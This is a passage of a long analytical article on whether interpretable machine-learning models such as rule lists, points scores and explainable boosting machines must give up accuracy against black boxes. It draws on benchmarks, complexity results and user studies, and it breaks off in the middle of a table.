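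Noise doesn't simplify the relationship between symptoms and deaths, so with enough patients a complex model could still learn that relationship and keep its advantage of 1.2 points. Semenova and colleagues concede that the link between noise and Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, but they still call it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in fields such as health care and lending. Their results give good reason to try a readable model in those fields, but don't guarantee that one will be as accurate as the best black box.

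### Where the conditions fail

Rudin went further in 2025, writing that the Rashomon effect "nullifies the Occam Dilemma", Breiman's name for the conflict between simplicity and accuracy. If many models are good, some are probably interpretable, so a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off would not generally occur together. Her claim requires that outcomes be noisy enough to produce the effect and that simple models be able to approximate complex ones well.

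The cost depends largely on which models count as simple. Rudin includes any that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as generalised additive models, which add up one curve for each feature. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending must change by the same amount with every year of age. An additive model can let the risk fall with age and then level off, as Rudin expects it to. Allowing such curves enlarges H_I and reduces its approximation error, though people may find twenty curves harder to follow than five points on a card.

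The conclusion follows almost by definition once both conditions hold, so the dispute is about how often they do. Images and language, where Rudin had already accepted that neural networks dominate, fail the first condition because the outcomes are not noisy, as when a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't. Images also fail the approximation condition, since a short score based on individual pixels can't recognise a chair that might appear anywhere in the picture. Predicting from a medical scan whether a tumour will return is a noisy task, but the inputs are still pixels, so the noise gives no reason to expect a good points score.

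A task with little noise need not involve a trade-off either. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well because the digits are distinct. By contrast, suppose that a machine fails exactly when an odd number of its ten switches are on, and that every combination is equally likely. A decision tree that uses only nine of the switches does no better than a coin toss. Yet the rule takes one sentence to state, so how simple a task is can depend on the form of the model.

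### Copying a model and predicting outcomes

These arguments concern models that predict what happens to people. Copying an existing black box is a different task, as Rudin and colleagues point out. The black box always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise. If its function is complicated, few models will match it closely, and probably none will be simple. A simple copy will therefore usually lose accuracy, whereas a simple model of noisy outcomes need not. Rao's theorem about short explanations also concerns copying, since it compares an explanation with the model rather than with real outcomes.

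For example, suppose the hospital uses both its points score and its ensemble of 500 trees to predict which of 1,000 patients will die, and the two disagree about 100 patients. Exactly one of them must be right about each of these patients. If the ensemble is right about 52 and the score about 48, the score makes only four more mistakes than the ensemble in 1,000 predictions, even though it fails to match the ensemble for 10% of patients. Some of the disagreements may come from chance patterns in the training data that the ensemble learned. An exact copy would have to reproduce these patterns, but they make predictions of deaths less accurate.

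Explaining a black box and building a readable model are different tasks, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. If LIME misdescribes a black box, it doesn't follow that a readable model would predict badly. Likewise, an accurate points score doesn't explain an ensemble just because the two have the same error rate.

The distinction disappears when a complicated rule determines the outcome. Predicting a lender's automated decisions, for example, means copying the lender's model, and a simple model may do this badly however much data a broker collects.

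### The price of interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) place models on a sliding scale of interpretability, whereas the methods so far treat a model as either interpretable or not. They describe a model as a series of small steps, such as adding a feature to a formula or a question to a tree. In the simplest version, a model with fewer steps is more interpretable. For each number of steps, they look for the model with the smallest error. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy a team gives up by stopping earlier.

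They applied this to average test scores in Californian schools. A formula that used only the percentage of pupils entitled to reduced-price lunches had a mean squared error of 0.122, while the best formula with all ten available features reached 0.095. Four changes to the first formula cut its error to 0.097, closing 93% of the gap with four features. The changes were, in order, to add the district's average income, adjust the weight on reduced-price lunches to allow for it, add the percentage of pupils learning English, and add the school's spending per pupil.

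The remaining difference of 0.002 is very small, but it measures only part of the accuracy given up for interpretability. The comparison is between linear formulas, so it doesn't show whether a neural network would have done much better. The researchers also appear to have measured the errors on the same schools they used to fit the formulas. If so, extra features could only make the fit look better, and the shorter formula might have been at least as accurate on new schools.

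Counting steps is also a rough measure of how readable a model is. In an example that Bertsimas and colleagues invented, the best formula for a child's age is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight, both on standardised scales. Someone who reads the weight term first will think heavier children are younger, although the opposite is true. The weight term makes sense only once height is in the formula. Bertsimas and colleagues can therefore also score a model by its accuracy at each step. By that measure, a reader might prefer a less accurate formula whose first step already makes good predictions. How much accuracy a team gives up for interpretability then depends on which measure it has chosen.

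### The cost of searching

Even when a good readable model exists, finding it may take a lot of computation. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants a rule with three alternatives, such as "breathless and confused, or low blood pressure and over 65, or cancer". If the problem classes RP and NP are different, which nobody has proved, there is no efficient general method for finding such rules, even when one of them fits the data perfectly.

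The same rule can also be written as a list of conditions that a patient must meet in full. The example becomes four conditions, beginning with "breathless or low blood pressure or cancer". A computer can easily find rules in this form by starting with every possible condition and deleting each one that any admitted patient fails to meet. With 20 possible findings, each either present or absent, it starts with 40³, or 64,000, conditions. But if each alternative in the original rule contained ten findings, the list would have 1,000 conditions and few doctors would read it. The easier search also needs more data, because the standard estimate of the number of cases required grows with the cube of the number of findings instead of in proportion to it. In this example, insisting on the original, more readable form loses no accuracy in principle, but it can make the model too hard to find.

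For tables of moderate size, finding an interpretable model often takes little computing time. Bertsimas and colleagues could solve their problem exactly for up to about ten features and ten steps. On a small dataset with six features, this took five seconds, and a shortcut found the same answer in 0.02 seconds. Rudin and colleagues report that software took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven leaves for the FICO data. The tree classified about 72% of borrowers correctly, roughly as many as the best black-box models. Other programs can list every good small tree for a typical dataset within minutes, so doctors or lenders can pick one that also fits what they know.

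Rudin and colleagues recommend training black boxes first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with modern methods for building readable models. The boosted trees can help with this, because one program speeds up its search by considering only the questions used in those trees. A hospital runs the search once, while a loss of accuracy affects every later patient, so an extra day of computing matters little by comparison. If the search fails, the hospital may not know whether no good readable model exists or its software missed one. Only a method that proves its model is the best of its kind can settle that, and only for that kind of model.

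## Benchmarks of interpretable models against black boxes

Researchers use benchmarks to study how often the search for an accurate interpretable model fails, because a failure on one hospital's records doesn't show how common such failures are. They fit several kinds of model to the same datasets and score each on cases left out of its training data. The results depend heavily on which interpretable models are included. The strongest ones learn quite differently from the single decision trees that Breiman rated in 2001.

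### How the interpretable models learn

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader works through until one applies. Rudin describes a program called CORELS that looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to justify its penalty. Trying every possible list on a laptop could take far too long, so CORELS has to rule out most of them without evaluating them. For example, a rule that decides fewer than 1% of the cases can't correct 1% of them, so the best list won't contain it. And if the error plus penalty from the first two rules of a list is already higher than the total for the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with those two. On records of defendants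 in Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list was better.

Programs that build sparse trees minimise the same kind of sum but count leaves instead of rules. Rudin says that older methods such as CART may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. But the proof that a tree is best covers only the training data, so another tree may do better on new cases. Rudin also reports that in 2017 a commercial program for optimised trees often did no better than CART.

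The points in a score have to be small whole numbers. Rudin warns that rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression tends to make the score inaccurate. For instance, a coefficient of 0.4 would become 0 and one of 0.6 would become 1. A program called RiskSLIM therefore searches the whole numbers directly. This is hard because 20 features, each with 11 possible point values (−5 to 5), allow about 7 × 10²⁰ scores.

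One of its scores predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds one point each for having at least two earlier arrests, having at least five, having any arrest under a local ordinance, and being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. For a total of s points, the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(1−s)). A man of 22 with three earlier arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, has 3 points and a risk of 88.1%. A man of 45 with no earlier arrests has −1 point and a risk of 11.9%.

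The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalised additive model, so it adds up one curve per feature. To predict patients' risk, for example, it starts by giving every patient the same risk. Then it fits a very small tree to the errors using age alone, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to its predictions. It does the same with each of the other features in turn, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The trees for age add up to a single curve that a doctor can look at.

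Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues added pairs of features to such models in 2013. For example, fast breathing might be more dangerous in old patients than in young ones, which separate curves for age and breathing rate can't show. The program looks for the pairs that would most reduce the remaining errors and fits a grid of values for each. A patient's prediction is then the starting value plus a height from each curve and a cell from each grid. Ordinary boosted trees, such as those made by LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost, learn in much the same way, except that one tree can combine many features. Comparing them with an EBM therefore roughly measures how much accuracy is lost by giving up those larger combinations.

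### Early comparisons

In 2011 Ulf Johansson and colleagues compared opaque and readable methods on 16 classification tasks from drug discovery. The opaque methods were generally more accurate, but on average, choosing a readable one reduced accuracy by less than 5% and AUC by less than 0.1. They considered this a limited penalty, and it may be for a chemist, who will test the most promising compounds in a laboratory anyway. But a loss of 0.1 in AUC would be more than three times the gap between the hospital's invented points score and its ensemble.

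The best-known example of an interpretable model losing no accuracy is Rudin's comparison of CORELS with COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use. On the Broward County data, CORELS produced three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests.

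That is strong evidence that courts in Broward County were getting no extra accuracy from a secret product with more than 130 inputs. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than using a learning algorithm to fit it to data. Rudin partly addresses this by citing studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending. A 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, including Rudin, also found that interpretable models did as well as black boxes. However, rearrest is a noisy outcome, and noise tends to narrow the gap between models.

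### Additive models and boosted trees

Sven Kruschel and colleagues published a broader test in 2025, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets, and tuned each one thoroughly, which took 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns). This means that interpretable models do not always perform worse, but it does not establish how often they do.

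Additive models can also include neural networks. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) used a separate small network for each rating factor and each selected pair of factors. They also made the resulting curves smooth and, where it made sense, required them to only rise or only fall. On real and simulated insurance data, their model predicted better than the other methods, including black boxes, in most cases. They had every reason to tune their own model well, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

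*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a benchmark of interpretable models against black boxes. The researchers checked 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only the 51 they judged realistic, sound and distinct. They tried each tunable method with its default settings and with 200 random alternatives, training about 25 million models in all. The developers of the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an interpretable model, supplied its range of settings, so the comparison was fair to the EBM.

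TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every two methods, and a method rated d points higher than another should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their matches. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. The website Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the leaderboard of 10 June 2026. The last column below applies the formula to its ratings.

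| Method, best version | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained network) | 1,673 | 91% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,513 | 80% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,433 | 72% |
| EBM | 1,272 | – |
| Random forest | 1,171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 14% |

The EBM beats the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001, so a hospital that replaced a random forest with an EBM would probably gain both accuracy and readability. But the best black boxes have improved more. TabPFN is a network pretrained on about 100 million artificial tables. A user gives it the records of past patients and of a new patient, and it returns a prediction in one pass, without fitting a new model. Unlike a random forest, it has no trees to inspect afterwards, because the prediction depends on every patient in the table at once.

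Elo shows how often a method wins, not by how much. Lennart Purucker's *New LBs*, a set of results from TabArena's launch, also gives the size of the gaps between methods on the 38 classification datasets. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.9% less error than the tuned EBM and 9.8% less than tuned LightGBM. For yes-or-no predictions, TabArena counts error as 1 minus the AUC. If those averages held for a task on which the best method had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM would have about 0.889 and the EBM about 0.882. A method can thus win almost three-quarters of the time by margins that many users would not notice. The best method averaged 29.2% less error than logistic regression, which would have an AUC of about 0.859 in the same example. A team that insists on an interpretable model therefore gives up much more performance with an older kind, such as logistic regression, than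 with an EBM.

### What a small gap means for people

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) think their comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* counts somewhat against Rudin's view. They tuned four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) and split each dataset into training and test cases 20 different ways. The black boxes had an AUC of 0.917, averaged over the four kinds, compared with 0.900 for an additive model made of smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear model.

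A hypothetical clinic that screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom are ill, illustrates the difference of 0.017 between the black boxes and the additive model. The example assumes that each model's scores follow one bell curve for the ill and another of equal width for the healthy. If the clinic sets each model to flag 10% of the healthy, each produces 950 false alarms. The black box then finds about 375 of the ill people and the additive model about 351, so the clinic would miss about 24 more ill people with the additive model.

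If the clinic could follow up half of the healthy people, the difference would shrink to about five people, because both models would find nearly everyone who was ill. The same gap in AUC can therefore mean a large or small difference in how many ill people are missed, and a clinic can't tell which from AUC alone. Real scores rarely follow bell curves, so the additive model could even do better at the clinic's threshold.

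The measured gap is uncertain. It comes from the eight classification datasets among the study's 13, and two of those eight are about wine quality. The published margins of error, about ±0.004, account only for how the cases were divided, not for which datasets the researchers chose. The black-box figure averages four models, so a team that picked the best one for each task could have gained more. But an EBM would have recovered some of the difference by using grids for pairs of features, which the additive model lacked.

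Selbæk and Hammer also rebuilt predictions from explanations of the black boxes. They averaged the SHAP values for each feature into a curve and summed the curves, which gave an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's. They argue that a team can therefore use the black box, keep its accuracy, and still learn from the explanation nearly everything the additive model would have shown. But they attribute the black box's remaining advantage to combinations of features, which a sum of separate curves can't express. If they are right, the explanation omits the source of that advantage.

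An interpretable model's losses can also be concentrated in a small share of cases, which an average doesn't show. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that settles 93.5% of cases with readable rules. With a set penalty for each kind of mistake, its average penalty was 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost. The rules come from two readable methods. For kidneys on which both methods had qualified to decide, the penalty was only 4.8% higher. Where only one had qualified, it was 20% or 28% higher, depending on the method. Those harder cases made up 14.2% of the kidneys but about two-thirds of the extra penalty. A hospital with results like these could use the rules for most kidneys and closer scrutiny, or a black box, for the rest.

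### Tuning, features and the choice of datasets

In the TabArena launch results, whether the interpretable model beat a black box depended on tuning and on which black box was chosen. With default settings, the EBM had a rating of 1,265 on the classification tasks, above LightGBM's 1,198 but below CatBoost's 1,454. Tuning LightGBM and averaging its best versions raised it to 1,537, while the same treatment raised the EBM to 1,356.

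The EBM's score also slightly overstates what readable models achieve, because the version on the June leaderboard averages several EBMs. A hospital would have to merge them into one set of curves before anyone could read the model. The leaderboard omits most other interpretable models, including optimised rule lists and whole-number scores, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy those lose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) criticises most benchmarks for concentrating on general-purpose methods, and compares 16 interpretable methods with each other.

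Rudin's claim that complex and simple models perform alike applies to data whose features are already meaningful. One dataset in Selbæk and Hammer's study describes 699 breast tissue samples by nine features, such as how uniform the cells are in size. A doctor graded each feature from 1 to 10 after looking through a microscope. Any reasonable model can do well with these grades, because a person has already done the hard part, which is making the features meaningful. The benchmark shows that interpretable models can use such grades, but it doesn't measure what it takes to obtain them.

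In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues used each dataset's features as they found them, and they acknowledge that better features could improve performance and change the ranking. Rudin recommends repeatedly inspecting a model and repairing its data, but a leaderboard on fixed data can't measure the gains from this process. Even if it could, interpretable models might not win, because a team can also give the improved features to a black box.

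The choice of datasets also affects the results. Selbæk and Hammer reasonably left out tables made up mostly of yes-or-no features, because a curve through two values is only a straight line. But many medical and criminal records consist mostly of such features, and a points score might lose little accuracy on them. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and others call it "absolutely magical" that simple, accurate models exist for so many real datasets. Nobody can say what proportion of datasets have such models, because there is no list of all prediction problems from which to draw a fair sample.

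Nearly all these comparisons also split the data at random, so the test cases come from the same places and years as the training cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) shows how much this can affect a ranking. Some of its 142 datasets required models to predict for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, or for later dates. Pretrained networks like TabPFN did best on small datasets with random splits, but boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat them on new groups and on very large tables. The only interpretable method it tested was linear or logistic regression, so the paper can't show whether an EBM would lose less accuracy than a black box when moved to another hospital.

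Simple rules may sometimes predict better than a black box. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained small neural networks on records of breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, leaving out patients with extreme measurements. They then evolved sets of if-then rules to imitate each network. The rules sometimes predicted better than the network they had copied, particularly for patients with extreme measurements. Kodavanti and colleagues think the rules kept the general patterns and dropped the noise. The networks had only two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, so a stronger black box might have been harder to beat.

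### Images and the cost of expert labour

None of these results carries over to images, where the inputs are pixels. The main attempt to build a comparable model for images is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a knee X-ray, a neural network first scores findings that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and a simpler model then grades the arthritis using only those scores. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct the score and get a new grade.

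Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, but did reduce it in identifying 200 species of bird from features such as wing colour. An ordinary network misclassified about 17.5% of the bird photographs, compared with about 20% for a bottleneck model with both stages trained together and about 24% for one with the stages trained one after the other. The last figure may be the fairest measure of the accuracy lost for readability, because joint training lets other information into the concept scores, which then no longer mean quite what their labels suggest. In every version, the first stage is still a black box, so a doctor can see that the network detected a bone spur, but not why. For text, no ready list of concepts covers everything a sentence might mean, so researchers who want interpretable language models have had to redesign the networks themselves.

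Somebody also has to label the concepts. If a hospital wanted ten findings marked on each of 10,000 X-rays and each label took a radiologist ten seconds, the work would fill nearly seven 40-hour weeks. An ordinary network would need only the final grade for each image. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models of tabular data also take significant effort, because specialists have to decide what counts as readable in their field and construct suitable features, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. She argues that in high-stakes uses an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

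That answer is less persuasive where experts are already overwhelmed. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. It observes for only about a week a year, yet its analysts are years behind and published an image from the 2018 data in 2024. Planned extensions would observe for three months a year and eventually year-round. Machine learning could clear the backlog, but making it interpretable would take specialists' time away from the data.

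Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretable methods in black hole imaging, provided that astronomers trust an opaque method only where other methods independently check its results. Several teams can do this by reconstructing the same black hole with different algorithms and comparing the images, but a hospital seldom has a second, independent way to measure a patient's risk of dying.

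## Whether simpler models are easier to explain

Benchmarks usually sort models by type, counting a logistic regression as interpretable and a random forest as a black box regardless of size. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton objected to this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), pointing out that people call a model transparent for three different reasons. They may be able to calculate its output from its input by hand in reasonable time, which makes the model simulatable. They may understand its parts, such as each input and coefficient. Or they may understand how it was trained, for instance because mathematicians have proved that the training method always finds the best answer.

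A linear model can fail the first two tests and still pass the third. Suppose the hospital records 20 measurements for each pneumonia patient, and an analyst tries to improve a logistic regression by adding the square of each measurement and the product of every pair. The model now has 20 + 20 + 190 = 230 terms. To score one patient, a doctor would need 210 multiplications to form the new terms, 230 to apply the coefficients, and 230 additions. At ten seconds a step, that takes nearly two hours. She would also learn little from the coefficients. Breathing rate appears in 21 terms, so its effect depends on the other 19 measurements, and few people have an intuition for "breathing rate times blood sodium". Yet statisticians understand very well how a logistic regression is trained.

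By contrast, a neural network with five inputs and two hidden units has only 12 connections, and the doctor could work through it in under five minutes. Lipton concluded that a big enough linear model, rule list or tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes comparing the sizes of different types of model by counting the nodes in a tree (its questions and end points), the nodes in all the trees of a forest, and the connections in a neural network. The small network scores 12. A tree with eight questions on every path scores 511, and a forest of 500 such trees scores 255,500. The score is a fair measure of how much there is to read, but it doesn't measure whether the parts mean anything. It also makes the tree look harder to use than it is, because a doctor with one patient answers only eight of its 255 questions.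 She could work out the tree's prediction by hand in a minute without understanding what the tree does overall.

### How hard explanations are to compute

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared types of model mathematically, without relying on people's opinions. They chose several precise questions about a model's decision and worked out how the computing time needed to answer them grows with the size of the model. A question counts as easy if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. It counts as hard if no method can guarantee that, given widely held but unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

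One of their questions is which smallest set of features is enough to fix the output. Suppose the hospital admits everyone who scores at least 3 points. A man of 71 who is newly confused has 5 points, but his confusion alone is worth 3, so the hospital would admit him whatever his other findings were. "New confusion" is then the smallest sufficient reason. A program can find such a reason quickly for any linear model. It adds findings to the set, starting with those that most strongly favour the decision, until the remaining findings could not reverse it.

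A decision tree can check features that don't affect its output. Suppose a tree first checks whether a patient is 65 or over, then checks on both branches whether his blood pressure is low, and admits everyone for whom it is. A 71-year-old man with low blood pressure is admitted because of his blood pressure, and his age makes no difference. This is easy to see in a small tree, but in large trees, finding the smallest set of features that fixes the output is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The problem is harder still for neural networks, where even checking whether a given set of features fixes the output is computationally hard.

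In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extended this approach from single decisions to whole models. Among other questions, they asked which features can affect the decision for at least one patient. The table shows their answer in the last row, after the earlier results.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few findings would have to change to reverse this decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
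| Does this set of findings fix the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set that fixes it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Given some findings, how many combinations of the others lead to admission? | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Which findings can ever matter, for any patient? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Neural networks are never easier to explain than trees or linear models, which fits the common belief that simpler models are easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues also found some support for the belief that deeper networks are harder to explain. If a conjecture about complexity classes holds, finding the smallest change to an input that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. But whether trees or linear models are easier to explain depends on the question, and on two of the five questions linear models are in the same complexity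 class as neural networks.

The difficulty with linear models comes from their coefficients. If a score gives cancer 1 point and every other finding 2 or 4, and the hospital admits patients with 6 or more, cancer can change the decision only when the other findings add up to exactly 5. Even numbers never do, so cancer never affects who is admitted. With a hundred coefficients like 0.7312, a program would have to find out whether any combination of them falls just short of the threshold, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that. When the points are small whole numbers, the program can list every total the other findings could reach. Barceló and colleagues show that the counting question also becomes easy for such scores, and that a program can approximate the count efficiently for any linear model, but not for neural networks. Neither of the hardness results for linear models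 therefore applies to the hospital's points score.

For trees, it is easier to find out which features ever matter than to explain one decision as briefly as possible. Bassan and colleagues proved that a single decision can be explained by an enormous number of different sets of features, none of which can be shortened by dropping a feature, whereas a whole model has only one such set. A program can find that set by dropping features one at a time and checking whether any decision changes. "Hard" also refers to the worst case as models grow. With 20 yes-or-no findings, there are only about a million possible sets, and a computer could check them all against an ordinary tree.

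### Combining readable models

A random forest consists of trees that people could read one at a time. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harder decisions become to explain when several models vote. With one linear model, it is easy to check whether a set of input values fixes the decision, or to find the smallest change that reverses it. Both tasks become hard with as few as two linear models.

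Combining trees causes less difficulty. For a fixed number of trees, most of the questions stay easy to answer, but the time grows steeply with each extra tree. The methods take roughly mᵏ steps for k trees with m end points each. Three trees with eight end points each need about 512 steps. Five hundred such trees would need about 10⁴⁵¹, so even small trees take too long if there are many of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones, though a person trying to read the trees might well prefer the shallow ones.

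These results apply to ensembles that vote on a yes-or-no answer. The hospital's ensemble averages risk estimates from 500 trees, which makes Shapley values much easier to compute. The Shapley values for an average are the average of the values for each tree, so a program that treats the features as independent can explain the trees one at a time and average the results. Whether an ensemble is hard to explain can therefore depend on whether the hospital wants to explain the risk or the decision to admit.

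These results all measure how much computation it takes to explain a model. Barceló and colleagues say they do not regard this as the definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. A computer may need only a fraction of a second to explain a decision tree that no doctor could understand, and researchers can find out what doctors understand only by testing them.

### Guessing what a model will predict

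The most careful test of this kind is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. Four groups of about 250 also had a linear model to help them. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The researchers built the models to give the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so these groups differed only in how the model looked. Their members first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

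People who could see the two-feature model's coefficients were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. The published test statistics imply that their average error was roughly 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups', which is a large effect. But people who could see all eight coefficients were the worst, below even those who saw none. A linear model with eight terms is tiny by machine learning standards, and anyone with a calculator could calculate its predictions exactly. Apparently, people didn't do the calculation, and the extra coefficients made their guesses worse.

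The researchers also tested whether people would notice a model's mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they badly overpriced an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. People who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it appeared again when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country.

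In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again did worse when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself, and their results fit that explanation well.

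So the harm seems to come from showing people a formula while they are judging a case, and a hospital could avoid much of it by designing the screen differently. The participants were also members of the public with no training in reading models. The researchers used the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would get wrong, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Visible coefficients may help a developer looking for faults more than they help someone making a decision.

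People can also misunderstand an explanation that leaves nothing out. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants correctly understood a feature importance chart or a decision boundary plot more often than a display of the model's full structure. Seeing the full structure first did not consistently improve their answers about the other explanations.

### Teachers, property workers and random forests

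Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared different types of model on two public policy problems. The first was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know which to inspect. The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first problem and 168 who worked in property for the second.

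Each participant used one interpretable model and one black box. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula, and the black box was a random forest with or without SHAP values. For every model, participants saw a list of the features that mattered most overall. They had to predict the model's output for one pupil or house and name the model's most important feature.

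Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task. People were best at predicting the output of the forest without SHAP values in the education study, and of the forest with SHAP values in the housing study. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they used the decision tree, because they tended to pick the question at the top of the diagram whether or not it mattered most. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

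This is evidence against the assumption that a readable model is automatically easier for its users, but it does not show that the two kinds are equally explainable. Each comparison rests on about 160 answers per group. If around 70% of the answers in both groups were right, chance could produce a gap of up to about 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. A teacher can also guess that a model will fail a pupil with poor marks and many absences without knowing anything about the model. Participants took only nine or ten minutes over the whole survey, which left little time to work through a formula. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the other task confused some people, who named the feature that mattered most for the individual pupil they were shown.

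The study also measured accuracy, and on both problems the best black box was right about 89% of the time and the best interpretable model about 88%. The gap was wider among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, which are the ones assessors would visit. For those houses, the best black box was right about 85% of the time and the best interpretable model about 78%. If assessors visited 2,500 houses, the black box would send them to 175 more of the right ones. However, the black box that scored 85% was XGBoost, which no participant used. The random forest that participants used scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. The study therefore offers no example of a model that was both easier for people to predict and more accurate on this measure than every interpretable alternative.

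### Whether users agree with the chart

DARPA's chart placed methods on a smooth slope from the most explainable to the most accurate. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) tested this by measuring how explainable five common algorithms seemed to users, on four datasets covering low-stakes and high-stakes uses. They found that the trade-off was "much less gradual" than the usual straight line and changed with the situation. In his dissertation, Herm sorts the algorithms into three groups by explainability. A team that swaps one method for a slightly simpler one in the same group may therefore lose accuracy without making the model seem more explainable to its users.

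The title of the journal version of this work, *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022), is sound advice about universal rankings. But the work measured perceptions, and people can be wrong about what they understand. In the first apartment experiment, participants were more confident in the two-feature model with visible coefficients than in the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed its predictions no more closely.

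### Features that people understand

Nearly every explanation of a model for tabular data mentions the model's features, so the explanation can be no clearer than those features are. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. The applicant knows what income is but can only guess how the bank measured character. A two-line rule that used both features would pass Lipton's test of simulatability for the bank's staff, who have the numbers, but would tell the applicant very little.

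Rossberg and colleagues used responses from 1,440 people to develop a questionnaire on how well people understand the features a model uses. It has eight or nine items, depending on whether the feature is a number or a category. They cover whether people understand what the feature means, how it was measured, and why it would help predict the outcome. The scores record what people think they understand, so someone who is confidently mistaken about a feature would rate it highly.

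In a small trial reported in *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the questionnaire to choose features for two tasks, predicting which customers would leave a phone company and which people smoked. They converted the ratings to a scale from 1 (easiest to understand) to 5 (hardest). The hardest feature was hearing in the left ear, at 3.38, probably because people did not know what scale the numbers were on. The researchers then trained two versions of each model. One used the five most predictive features, and the other used the five that people found easiest among the ten most predictive.

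| Task and model | Accuracy, most predictive features | Accuracy, easier features | Average difficulty |
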